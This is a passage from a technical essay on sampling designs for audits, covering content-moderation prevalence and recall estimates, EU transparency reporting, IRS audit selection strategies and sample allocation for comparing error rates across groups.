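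The evidence on precision comes from a simulation that drew samples of 10,000 from 300,000 invented items with a prevalence of 0.48%. The table shows how the score exponent affected the results, with interval widths given relative to the width at an exponent of 1. The last column is calculated from the score distributions that Dobi and colleagues report, on the assumption that the analyst divides by the known total of views.

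| Score exponent γ | Violations in sample | Kish's effective sample size, per review | Interval width, simulated | Width with known total, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 1.00 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 0.43 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| 2 | about 5% | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.01 | 2.9 | 0.42 |

The interval was about 46% narrower with an exponent of 1 than with an exponent of 0. An exponent of 4 made it 2.9 times as wide as it was with an exponent of 1, although violations made up a fifth of the sample.

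The exponent of 1 helped because the simulated scores are heavily compressed. About 70% of items scored 0.8 break the rule, compared with roughly one in 100,000 of those scored 0.2. If the scores were true probabilities, the square-root rule would give an exponent of one half. Dobi and colleagues advise running exponents of 0 and 1 side by side for a few days and comparing the actual interval widths. One half is probably worth trying as well.

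The failure at 4 comes from estimating the total number of views. A harmless item with a score of 0.02 counts 10,000 times as much as one with a score of 0.2, so a few such items dominate the denominator. Pinterest's logs contain the true total, and dividing by it would have removed the problem in this simulation.

An exponent of 4 is still risky, because the simulation has almost no violations that the classifier confidently misses, with fewer than one in 5,000 scoring below 0.2. If 1% of violations had a score of 0.05, the variance with a known total would rise by about 15% for an exponent of 1 but more than 300-fold for an exponent of 4.

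Dobi and colleagues also simulated a score that had become less accurate, keeping the exponent at 1. Moderate damage widened the interval by 27% and severe damage by 63%, while the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth. Even the severely damaged score gave intervals about 12% narrower than sampling by views alone. Kish's effective sample size hardly changed, but the share of violations in the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8%, so the team also monitors the number of violations found.

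At Pinterest, inconsistent labels and changes in the mix of topics often cause more of the day-to-day variation in measured prevalence than sampling error does. A few false flags from the language model can also greatly inflate the estimate when prevalence is low. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure, but corrects it if the false-flag rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence or if bias in the labels could be mistaken for a real trend.

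Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, also use the daily labels to estimate how common a category of content is within each band of scores. They then apply these rates to the views in about 100 product experiments a day, without new labels. In about 300 checks against a fresh labelled sample, their 95% interval contained the sample's estimate 92% of the time. Those estimates have sampling error too, so a figure slightly below 95% is unsurprising.

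The method assumes that each band's rate is the same in every experiment, which may not hold when the experiment filters items by their score. In one test, Pinterest filtered out items with high scores for a category. The category's prevalence fell by 19% according to the labelled samples and by 27% according to the score bands. For a second filter, the falls were 24% and 36%. Chance could explain part of these gaps, but a platform that filters by a score should not rely on that score alone to measure the filter's effect.

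### Recall on Reddit

Prevalence can fall because moderation improves or because people post fewer violations. A platform can tell these causes apart by measuring recall, the share of violations that the system catches. It can estimate precision, the share of removals that are correct, by reviewing a sample of removed posts. Estimating recall also requires estimating how many violations are still up, and these are rare among a huge number of harmless posts.

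The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia, in *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act*, argue that these indicators should be precision and recall. Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is misleading when violations are rare. A simple keyword filter they built for a set of 1.7 million comments was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic ones.

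They then estimated recall for personal attacks in six Reddit forums, using comments from December 2022. A classifier trained on another forum scored the visible comments. They divided these into eight equal groups by score and labelled 50 from each. In r/politics, 7.0% of visible comments were personal attacks, and moderators had removed comments equal to 0.77% of the total. If every removal was a personal attack, recall was

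0.77/(0.77 + 7.0) = 9.9%.

The highest recall was 84%, in r/legaladvice. These figures are upper bounds, because many comments may have been removed for reasons other than personal attacks. Moderators of r/legaladvice also remove off-topic comments, and if only a tenth of the removals there were personal attacks, recall would be about 34%. People made some of the removals, so the figures don't measure automated moderation alone.

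Wei and colleagues calculated that stratified sampling, with an allocation based on the first labels, would need 15% to 42% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same precision. The reduction is modest because the classifier came from a different forum and personal attacks were fairly common.

The published intervals look far too narrow. For r/legaladvice, the visible rate is 1.5%, or six attacks in 400 labels, with an interval of 1.25% to 1.75%. The exact binomial interval for six in 400 is about 0.6% to 3.2%, and the strata would narrow it only slightly. With that wider interval, recall could be anywhere from about 70% to 93% even if every removal was a personal attack, whereas the published range is 81% to 86%.

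### What EU law requires

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) made the reporting duty more specific. Its templates require platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall for each type of automated moderation system, and very large platforms must also report these indicators for each official EU language. Platforms must also report a measure of exposure to illegal or rule-breaking content. The instructions suggest the percentage of views that such content receives, known as prevalence.

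The templates do not prescribe a sampling design, sample size or confidence interval. Platforms must explain in at most 5,000 characters how they calculated the indicators. The instructions also call for "recall for automatically removed content", which makes little sense if taken literally. Removed content excludes the violations a system missed, so a platform that sampled only its removals could report perfect recall.

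*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports under these templates, which cover the second half of 2025 and use the platforms' own figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86% | 0.15% |
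| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96% | 99.96% |

If YouTube's three figures for user content describe the same set of items, about 1.1% of those items broke the rules, and the automated system caught almost none of them. A system that removed nothing would have had the same accuracy to one decimal place. The table can't show which platform moderates best, because each chose its own test data and method.

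Only Facebook and Instagram, of the eight platforms Trujillo and colleagues studied, reported the indicators for all 24 official languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke them down by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Separate estimates for each language need many more labels. Wei and colleagues calculated that estimating the share of personal attacks left up in r/AskReddit to within 20% of its value takes 2,142 labels with random sampling and 1,425 with stratified sampling. Doing the same for 24 languages would take about 51,000 labels with random sampling or 34,000 with stratified sampling.

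## Tax audits that must both find errors and measure them

Tax authorities, like content platforms, want to catch violations and also to know how many they miss. An audit sample that is good for one purpose is often poor for the other. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) deals with this conflict by running two programmes. Operational audits are meant to collect unpaid tax, so the IRS is more likely to audit a return if a risk score predicts a large correction. The National Research Program audits a stratified random sample, about 15,000 returns a year in the period the paper covers. Analysts use this sample to fit the risk score and to estimate the tax gap, which is the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay voluntarily and on time.

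The IRS can't simply pool the results of research audits and operational audits. A research audit checks a return almost line by line, while an operational audit looks at specific issues and can miss errors elsewhere. Analysts would also need to know each return's chance of being selected for an operational audit to weight it correctly. Separate random audits avoid both problems, but roughly half of them find nothing to correct, and critics object to the burden on people who paid the right tax.

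Even a research audit misses some errors. The IRS adjusts for this with a statistical model that raises its estimate of individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO. IRS officials told GAO the adjustment is hard to check because they can't audit the same taxpayer twice.

### The shrinking random sample

The research sample is now much smaller than 15,000. GAO lists about 14,200 returns for tax year 2015, 3,400 for 2016 and 4,000 for 2021, the size officials expected to keep. The IRS dropped the traditional design after tax year 2019 and now uses AI models to draw two samples. The first has 1,500 returns, drawn at random from subgroups so that every return has a chance of selection. The second has 2,500 returns likely to need a large correction. If only the first sample can support an unbiased estimate,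 and each return is as informative as before, the confidence interval for a single year would be about three times as wide as it was with 14,200 returns.

The programme was still running in 2025. IRS officials finalised a memo on its annual sampling method that August, but in May they had paused work on a process for validating the AI models, according to GAO. *The State of Federal Tax Administration in 2026* (Holtzblatt, 2026) reports that one in four revenue agents left the agency between January and May 2025. Audit revenue fell by 35% in the 2025 fiscal year, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026).

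The IRS has also fallen behind on measurement. It had planned to update its tax gap estimates in autumn 2025, but the update was still delayed in 2026, according to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. The latest projection, $696 billion for 2022, relies partly on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016. By April 2026, 25 million people had claimed a new deduction for overtime pay, but Holtzblatt expects no reliable data on errors in these claims before the deduction expires at the end of 2028.

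### Three strategies tested on past audits

Henderson and colleagues tested whether one sample could both find errors and measure them. They used research audits from 2006 to 2014, whose results were already known, and treated them as the whole population. Each year, each strategy selected 600 of about 11,000 returns, with the results available only after a delay. All the strategies selected returns at random for the first two years. After that, a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, predicted the correction each return would need. They repeated the test on 20 random subsets of the data.

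The simplest strategy, ε-greedy, assigns a share ε of the audits at random and the rest to the returns with the highest predicted corrections. With ε at zero, it is purely greedy. The optimistic strategy adds a bonus to a return's prediction when the model's trees disagree about it, so it also selects returns the model is unsure about. Both estimate the average correction from the model's predictions for all returns.

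The third strategy, Adaptive Bin Sampling, keeps known selection probabilities. For a budget of K audits, it works as follows.

1. It selects the g returns with the highest predictions. These form a take-all stratum, with π = 1.
2. It transforms each remaining prediction r into exp(αr), or into a similar S-shaped curve. A larger concentration parameter α puts more of the sample on risky returns.
3. It groups the returns into bins with similar transformed values. Each bin must hold at least m = K − g returns, so that it can't run out.
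4. It gives each bin a share s_h of the draws, equal to the bin's average transformed value divided by the sum of these averages. A minimum share stops any bin from being almost ignored, much like the uniform part of a defensive mixture.
5. It makes m draws. Each one picks a bin at random using these shares, then an unselected return at random within it.

A return in bin h, which holds N_h returns, therefore has the inclusion probability

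π = m s_h/N_h.

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator then gives an unbiased estimate of the total, counting each greedily chosen return once. The model is updated with the new audits before the next round.

The benefits example shows the effect of α. Suppose the three score bands serve as bins, nothing is chosen greedily, and the predictions are the true error rates, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| α | Minimum share | Expected reviews (high, medium, low) | Errors found | Standard error (points) |
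|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 667, 667, 667 | 74 | 0.12 |
| 1 | none | 1,129, 455, 416 | 118 | 0.15 |
| 5 | none | 1,966, 21, 13 | 197 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 1,900, 50, 50 | 191 | 0.44 |

With the minimum share, the standard error falls by nearly half and the audit finds only six fewer errors. But a bin's share depends on its risk and not its size, so the low-risk band can never get more reviews than the high-risk band. With these bins, the method can't reproduce the Neyman split, which gives the low-risk band more than half of the reviews.

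### Revenue, bias and variance

The table shows the best settings for each strategy. Revenue is the extra tax found over nine years, and the errors are percentages of the true average correction. Audits that found less than $200 count as "no change".

| Strategy | Revenue | Bias | Standard deviation | Root mean squared error | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 21.5% | 36.5% |
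| Optimistic, small bonus | $42.4m | 15.3% | 9.4% | 20.9% | 38.6% |
| Optimistic, large bonus | $40.7m | 15.6% | 10.2% | 22.2% | 40.7% |
| 10% random, model estimate | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 10.5% | 38.3% |
| 10% random, estimate from random part only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 40.8% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bins, first setting | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 34.2% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bins, second setting | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 26.8% | 38.3% |
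| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 13.1% | 53.1% |

(The last row's root mean squared error should not be below its standard deviation, so one of those two figures is probably wrong.)

All the targeted strategies found more than three times as much tax as random selection, and the differences among the targeted strategies are within the margin of error. The optimistic strategy audited more people with incomes above $1 million than the greedy one, without finding more tax. It chose these returns because the model was least certain about them, not because they were more profitable to audit. Income is only one aspect of fairness, since tax audits have also shown racial disparities.

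The strategies differ much more in how well they measure. The greedy strategy's estimates were off by 16.4% on average, because the model learns mostly from returns that already look risky but must predict all the others. Picking 10% of returns at random cut this bias to 6.1%. The random part alone gives an unbiased estimate in theory, but it has only 60 audits a year, so the estimate is very noisy.

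Adaptive Bin Sampling had almost no bias. Its second setting cut the standard deviation from 37.4% to 24.5%. Henderson and colleagues describe this as a 35% cut in variance, but the variance fell by 57%. Even so, with 600 audits it was only about as precise as 216 random audits.

Both settings chose 480 returns greedily and drew only 120 at random. With ε at 20%, the simpler strategy also makes 120 random audits. It brought in $38.7 million, and an estimate from its random audits alone had a standard deviation of 29.9%. The second setting brought in more revenue and had a lower standard deviation. Some of its advantage may come from including the 480 greedy audits in the estimate, which an auditor could do without bins.

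The biased model estimate with 10% random selection had by far the lowest root mean squared error of the targeted strategies. But Henderson and colleagues consider such estimates unacceptable for many public uses, because nothing guarantees that the bias will stay small. US government guidance from 2018 required statistically valid estimates of improper payments with a margin of error of at most 3 percentage points, though later guidance gives agencies more discretion.

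The test also leaves out much of what a tax authority faces. It selects about 5% of the population, whereas the research programme covers about one return in 10,000, so real sampling weights would be far larger. It treats every audit as costing the same, and it leaves out deterrence, the effect of possible audits on how honestly people file.

### Entropy regularisation

Adaptive Bin Sampling gives every return in a bin the same probability of selection, whereas Chugg, Henderson and colleagues, in *Entropy Regularization for Population Estimation*, set a separate probability for each return. Ideally, they would maximise expected revenue minus a penalty for the variance of the estimate. For a sample of fixed size, however, that variance depends on joint inclusion probabilities, which make the problem intractable, so they replace the penalty with a reward for entropy, a measure of how evenly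 the selection probabilities are spread.

For a single draw, the best probabilities are proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the predicted revenue and β sets the importance of entropy. For K draws, a computer multiplies the probabilities by K, sets any above 1 to 1 and recalculates the rest. It then draws a random number u between 0 and 1 for each return and selects the K returns with the smallest values of

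u(1 − π)/((1 − u)π).

This procedure, called Pareto sampling, only approximates the intended probabilities, but the error shrinks as K grows. A variant shifts the probabilities towards predicted revenue instead of equality.

On four public datasets, including census surveys and insurance claims, both versions mostly gave lower variance than Adaptive Bin Sampling for the same revenue. The Horvitz–Thompson estimates had the least bias and the model's own estimates had the most. The difference estimator was in between, because errors in the probabilities left some of the model's mistakes uncorrected.

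An auditor of right-or-wrong decisions can avoid the substitute by using Poisson sampling, which has no awkward joint probabilities. The aim is then to maximise Σ πᵢpᵢ, the expected number of errors found, minus a multiple of Σ pᵢ/πᵢ, the part of the variance that depends on the design. For a fixed expected number of reviews, the solution is to make πᵢ proportional to

√(pᵢ/(c − pᵢ)),

where c is a constant above the largest pᵢ. A very large c gives the square-root rule, and a c close to the largest pᵢ concentrates reviews on the riskiest decisions. In the benefits example, this formula finds about 121 errors with the same standard error as a uniform sample, compared with about 107 for entropy-based probabilities.

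### Errors caught and errors left

A high number of errors found doesn't show how many remain. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, give an exact relation between the two in a study of which language-model answers to send for review. Let p be the overall error rate, b the share of cases reviewed and k the share of all errors that reviewers catch. The error rate among unreviewed cases is

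p(1 − k)/(1 − b).

The numerator is the number of missed errors per case in the population, and the denominator is the share of cases left unreviewed. When every case is reviewed, b is 1 and the rate is undefined.

In the benefits example, reviewing 2,000 decisions in the high band catches about 200 of the 4,600 errors, or 4.3%. The error rate among the unreviewed decisions is then 0.44%, barely below the original 0.46%. Reviewing the entire high band would catch 43% of the errors and leave an error rate of 0.27% among the remaining decisions.

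Gulati and Wunder point out that the share of errors caught and the remaining error rate are not independent evidence, since either one determines the other once p and b are known. They knew p because they had correct answers for every case, but an organisation that runs only targeted audits does not know p. If a separate uniform sample puts the month's errors between 1,600 and 7,600, the 200 errors caught could be 2.6% to 12.5% of the total.

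### One sample or two

An organisation with two programmes can still combine their results. Suppose a benefits auditor draws 1,000 reviews uniformly and 1,000 from the high band. The table compares estimates from the uniform half alone, from all 2,000 reviews with weighting, and from a single sample designed with the formula above to find the same number of errors. In the bad month, 1% of the low band is wrong.

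| Design | Reviews (high, medium, low) | Errors found | Standard error (points) | Standard error, bad month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two samples, uniform half only | 1,020, 180, 800 | 105 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Two samples, joint estimate | 1,020, 180, 800 | 105 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| One combined sample | 1,002, 426, 572 | 105 | 0.14 | 0.34 |

Much of the gain comes from using all the reviews in one estimate, which requires no change to the samples. Two separately analysed samples would need about 3,340 reviews instead of 2,000 to match the combined sample's precision and still find 105 errors. All the extra reviews would be of correct decisions, so combining the samples reduces the burden on people who did nothing wrong. A combined programme can also improve the score. In the tax test, a model trained only on the random audits found $1.3 million to $6.2 million less than one trained on all of them.

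Separate samples are easier to explain and defend. Anyone can check an error rate from a uniform sample by dividing two numbers, and the rate doesn't depend on a risk score or on correctly logged probabilities. In 2024, GAO found that the documents for the IRS's AI selection models lacked details an analyst would need to run the models, such as how to split the data. Such gaps would make a weighted estimate hard to reproduce, though the IRS has since added these details. Estimates that combine the two samples also require equally thorough reviews in both, which IRS operational audits don't provide.

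For most organisations, a joint estimate from the uniform and targeted samples is probably the best compromise. The auditor can publish it alongside the simpler estimate from the uniform sample alone. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the auditor should first check the logged selection probabilities and whether reviewers examined the targeted cases differently.

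## Oversampling groups to compare their error rates

An audit can measure the overall error rate well and still include too few cases from a small group to show whether that group has a higher error rate than others. Neyman allocation for the overall rate doesn't solve this, because it assigns few reviews to a small group that contributes little to that rate. To compare groups, the auditor has to sample the small group's decisions at a far higher rate than everyone else's.

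In a new example, a group receives 5% of a system's decisions, and 2% of those are wrong, compared with 1% of everyone else's. The auditor can review 2,000 decisions. A uniform sample of that size includes about 100 from the group, of which about two are wrong. The true difference between the two error rates is 1 percentage point, but the 95% interval for it is ±2.8 points.

The audit can also get the direction of the difference wrong. In 13% of samples, reviewers find no errors in the group, and the usual formula then gives a standard error of zero for the group's rate. If the estimated rate for everyone else is 1%, the interval for the difference runs from −1.45 to −0.55 percentage points. The auditor would conclude that the group has a lower error rate than everyone else, when its true rate is twice as high.

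### The best split for a difference

Suppose the auditor draws n₁ decisions at random from the group and n₂ from everyone else, and the outcomes have standard deviations S₁ and S₂. The variance of the estimated difference is

V = S₁²/n₁ + S₂²/n₂.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, V × (n₁ + n₂) is at least (S₁ + S₂)², and the two are equal when reviews are proportional to the standard deviations. With n reviews in total, the best split is therefore

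n₁ = n × S₁/(S₁ + S₂).

Group sizes don't appear in this formula. Here the standard deviations are 0.140 and 0.0995, so the group gets about 1,170 reviews and everyone else gets 830. The interval for the difference shrinks to ±1.05 points, but the variance of the overall error rate doubles.

Even with this split, the interval would exclude zero less than half the time. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of reviews an auditor needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference τ at the 5% significance level, it is

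n = (2.80 × (S₁ + S₂)/τ)².

In the example, this gives about 4,500 reviews with the best split. A uniform sample would need about 31,600.

Singh and colleagues assume that the system is fair and test for evidence against that assumption, which suits an outside auditor. They suggest that an organisation auditing itself might instead assume that the system is unfair. A small sample would then fail to clear the system, whereas in the ordinary test it usually fails to reveal a problem.

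The best split changes if the auditor reports a ratio instead of a difference. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* derives the best sampling for an odds ratio, which divides one group's odds of an outcome by the other's. Without a predictive model, the numbers of reviews in the two groups should be proportional to 1/S₁ and 1/S₂. In the example, this reverses the split to 830 reviews for the group and 1,170 for everyone else, because rarer errors are harder to measure in relative terms.

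### Rates whose denominators are unknown

Some comparisons between groups require no review. An organisation can use its own records to count how often it refuses claims from each group. An outside auditor who can only send test cases to the system has to sample, but doesn't need to know which decisions were right.

Measuring true and false positive rates requires knowing the true outcomes. Singh and colleagues illustrate how many cases this can take with a model that predicts whether Americans earn more than $50,000, comparing its results for Black and white people. Detecting a gap of 9 percentage points in the share predicted to be high earners takes 855 cases. Detecting a gap of 11 points in the true positive rate, the share of actual high earners whom the model identifies, takes 1,379, about 1.6 times as many. If the gaps were equal, the ratio would be more than two, because smaller gaps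 take more cases to detect.

Estimating the true positive rate takes more cases because only actual high earners count toward it. If they make up a share M of the group and the rate is r, the variance per sampled case is r(1 − r)/M.

Suppose the two-group example is about benefit claims, and 5% of claimants are ineligible both inside and outside the group. The false negative rate, the share of ineligible claimants whom the system approves, is 20% in the group and 10% outside it. The 1,170 reviews in the group include only about 58 ineligible claimants, so the interval for the 10-point difference is about ±14 points.

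The auditor can learn who is ineligible only by reviewing cases, but can give approvals with suspicious scores a higher chance of review and use the weighted ratio estimate. Reviewing more refusals helps estimate the false positive rate, since every false positive is a wrongful refusal.

### Compromises with the overall rate

An organisation usually wants both the overall rate and the comparison. One compromise is the power allocation that Bankier published in 1988, which Keto and Pahkinen (2017), in *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation*, describe alongside several others. It makes the reviews in group d proportional to

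X_d^q × S_d/p_d,

where p_d is the group's error rate and X_d is a measure of its size or importance. If X_d is the expected number of errors, q = 1 gives Neyman's allocation for the overall rate, and q = 0 ignores the groups' sizes.

Another option is to set a minimum precision for each group. The table compares these designs for the two-group example.

| Design | Reviews in the group | Interval for the difference (points) | Interval for the overall rate (points) |
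|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sample | 100 | ±2.8 | ±0.45 |
| Neyman, for the overall rate | 138 | ±2.4 | ±0.44 |
| Power allocation, q = 1/2 | 372 | ±1.5 | ±0.46 |
| Group's own rate within ±1 point | 753 | ±1.1 | ±0.53 |
| Equal split | 1,000 | ±1.1 | ±0.59 |
| Best for the difference | 1,169 | ±1.05 | ±0.64 |

The first few hundred extra reviews help the most. With 372 reviews in the group, the interval for the difference is almost half as wide as in a uniform sample, and the overall interval hardly changes. Increasing the group's reviews from 753 to 1,169 gains little.

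Meeting an error target for the overall estimate doesn't ensure that the estimate for each group meets it, as Ko, Ziani and colleagues (2024) show in *Fairness Issues and Mitigations in (Differentially Private) Socio-Demographic Data Processes*. They simulated a 1% survey of incomes in Nebraska, sampling each racial group in proportion to its size. The overall error was well within its target, but errors were systematically larger for Native, Black and Asian residents than for white residents, and often missed the target. Ko and colleagues instead find the cheapest survey that meets a target in every group, using Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution but is very conservative. In the two-group example, it would require 3,920 reviews to estimate the group's own rate to within ±1 point with 95% confidence, compared with 753 under the normal approximation.

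An auditor with several precision targets can reduce the number of reviews by solving for all the targets together. Another method is to work out the best allocation for each target separately and take the largest number for every group. In *More with Less*, Tam (2026) criticises the use of this method in statistical offices because it wastes money and doesn't guarantee the required precision. Suppose the auditor wants ±1.05 points for the difference in error rates and ±0.44 points for the overall rate. Taking the larger number for each group gives 1,169 + 1,862 = 3,031 reviews, while solving for both targets together gives 851 + 1,753 = 2,604.

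### Many groups and their intersections

People belong to several groups at once, so stratifying by every combination of m yes-or-no attributes gives 2^m strata, or 32 for five attributes. De Vos, Dhasade and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration*, studied auditors who each examine one attribute of the same system. They found that agreeing in advance to sample all the combinations equally can be worse than sampling separately and sharing the results.

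De Vos and colleagues give an example with two attributes, gender and disability, in which 2% of people are disabled. Suppose the auditors have 2,000 queries and outcomes vary equally in all four combinations. Splitting the queries equally among the combinations uses half of them on the 2% who are disabled. Compared with taking a separate sample of 1,000 for each attribute and combining the two with the correct weights, the equal split makes the standard error about 12% smaller for the disability comparison but 22% larger for the gender comparison. De Vos and colleagues measure only decision rates, but the same arithmetic applies to error rates.

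Some intersectional groups will have only a handful of reviews under any sampling design. Analysts often drop these groups or merge them into a category such as "other", according to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024). The paper instead fits a regression across all the groups, so that each group's estimate also draws on results from related groups. This was considerably more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially for small groups, and gave reliable results for some groups with fewer than 25 cases.

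Borrowing information between groups can also hide the difference an auditor is looking for. *SureMap* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which the analyst uses the overall rate as the estimate for every group, so the estimated difference between groups is always zero. With a uniform sample in the two-group example, this estimate of the group's rate still has a lower root mean squared error (about 1.0 point) than an estimate from the group's own 100 reviews (1.4 points).

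Keto and Pahkinen's simulation of Finnish apartment prices shows a subtler version of this problem. Their preferred allocation had the lowest average error across 14 districts, although it sampled nothing from the two smallest and used a model to estimate their prices. This worked because apartments in those two districts were close to the rest of the population in average price and size. A fairness audit can't assume that a small group resembles everyone else, because that is what it is meant to test.

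Comparing many groups also produces large gaps by chance. If ten groups all had an error rate of 1% and each got 200 reviews, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates would average about 2 percentage points. An auditor who reports the largest gap should compare it with the gap expected from chance alone.

### Adaptive group audits

Like Neyman's rule, the best split depends on unknown error rates, so several recent methods learn it during the audit. Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub (2025), in *An active learning framework for multi-group mean estimation*, make the reviews in each group proportional to

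S^(2p/(p + 1)),

where p is a number the analyst chooses. At p = 1 this minimises the sum of the variances of the group estimates, which for two groups is the best split for their difference. As p grows, the rule approaches S² and protects the group with the least precise estimate. In the two-group example, it would then assign 1,329 reviews to the group, and both error rates would have intervals of ±0.75 points.

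Their algorithm reviews one case at a time. It calculates an upper confidence limit for each group's standard deviation and picks the group with the most uncertainty relative to its reviews so far. Because it uses an upper limit, it can still pick a group whose first reviews contain no errors. However, plain averages can be slightly too low when errors are rare, for the same reason that pooling a pilot with the main sample can cause bias. Wei, Zhong and Li (2025) argue in *Exploration-free Algorithms for Multi-group Mean Estimation* that a separate exploration phase is unnecessary, because the best allocation samples every group heavily anyway.

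Adaptive allocation helps only if the model's error rates differ between groups. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) tests a method that directs human labels to the groups whose opinions a language model predicts worst. With 200 labels on whether replies were sarcastic, the method identified Black evaluators as the group with the most model errors and gave the best results of any method for them. Uniform sampling did slightly better on average across all ethnic groups. It also did better for every gender and age group, where the model's error rates were similar. The adaptive method's coverage fell to 85% for people over 50.

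*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) presents a method for finding the largest gap in decision rates among several groups. Each query contains one case from every group, and the answer shows only which cases the model treated more favourably. The auditor keeps a list of patterns that fit the answers so far and asks only about cases on which those patterns disagree. After 1,000 queries, the method generally gave much smaller errors than direct estimation. In one test, allowing a dishonest model owner to falsify up to 40% of the answers raised the average error only from 0.019 to 0.021.

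These savings depend on the model's answers following one of a known set of patterns. Human reviewers' judgments about which decisions were wrong rarely follow such a pattern, so an auditor measuring error rates still needs a random sample of reviews from each group.

### Groups with different cases

A precisely estimated difference in error rates can still be hard to interpret. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that even a model that is the best possible for every group would usually perform differently across groups, because the groups' cases differ.

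In the two-group example, suppose the system wrongly decides 0.5% of simple claims and 3% of complex ones, regardless of who makes them. If 60% of the group's claims are complex, compared with 20% of other people's, the error rate is 2% for the group and 1% for everyone else, and the gap is due entirely to the different mix of claims.

The auditor can test this by weighting the reviews so that both sets of claims have the same mix. Weighting both to the group's mix widens the interval from ±1.05 points to about ±1.8, because everyone else's 831 reviews include only about 166 complex claims. If the gap falls to zero after weighting, the remedy is probably to improve how the system handles complex claims. The group would still be harmed, since its members receive twice as many wrong decisions.

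### Racial disparities in US tax audits

Organisations often don't record the characteristic they need to compare. The IRS does not collect taxpayers' race or use it to select audits. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The study used about 148 million tax returns for 2014, so sampling error was negligible, and the range reflects uncertainty about which taxpayers were Black.

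They estimated each taxpayer's probability b of being Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They then estimated the difference in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers in two ways. The probabilistic estimate counts each taxpayer as partly Black and partly not, in the proportions b and 1 − b. The linear estimate is the slope of a regression of audits on b.

A hypothetical example shows how the two estimates differ. Half of taxpayers live in an area that is 80% Black, and the other half live in an area that is 20% Black. The tax authority audits 2.2% of Black taxpayers and 1.2% of others in the first area, and 2.0% and 1.0% in the second. Across both areas, the true gap between Black taxpayers and others is 1.12 percentage points. The researcher sees only the overall audit rates, which are 2.0% in the first area and 1.2% in the second.

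The probabilistic estimate of the gap is 1.84% − 1.36% = 0.48 points, which is too low because each group's average includes some people of the other race. The linear estimate is (2.0 − 1.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 1.33 points, which is too high because it includes the effect of the extra audits in the first area as if it were due to race, although people of both races there face them.

Elzayn and colleagues proved that the true gap lies between the two estimates under two conditions. Among people with the same b, Black taxpayers must be audited at least as often as others on average. Among people of the same race, audits must not become rarer on average as b rises. Both conditions held among about 2.5 million taxpayers whom they matched to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. The national estimates of the gap were 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, compared with an overall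 audit rate of 0.54%. The check was inconclusive for people who did not claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers, so the upper limit is less certain for them.

Between 70% and 73% of the gap came from differences among people who claimed this credit. To explain these differences, the researchers needed to know how much tax people had underreported, including people not selected for ordinary audits. They got this information from nearly 72,000 random research audits. Simulations based on these audits suggested that the gap arose largely from a policy of looking for overclaimed credits. If the IRS had instead selected credit claimants by total underreported tax, it would have audited Black claimants less often than others.

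Inferring group membership makes a sampled audit much less precise. In the invented case, the linear estimate from a uniform sample would need about 2.8 times as many reviews as a comparison with known race. The auditor can recover some of the lost precision by sampling more heavily where b is close to 0 or 1.

### The burden on the group

Oversampling a group means investigating its members more often. With the best split in the two-group example, a decision about a group member is about 27 times as likely to be reviewed as a decision about anyone else, and roughly 1,146 of the group's 1,169 reviews concern correct decisions. Such checks can harm the people investigated. Elzayn and colleagues write that the IRS typically freezes a low-income taxpayer's refund during an audit, that people who don't reply can lose the benefits they claimed, and that the experience can discourage eligible people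 from claiming again.

The sample can also make the group look worse than it is. Reviewers would find about 23 errors in the group and eight elsewhere, although the group accounts for less than 10% of all errors. An organisation that published the unweighted findings, or trained a model on them, would give the impression that most errors occur in this group.

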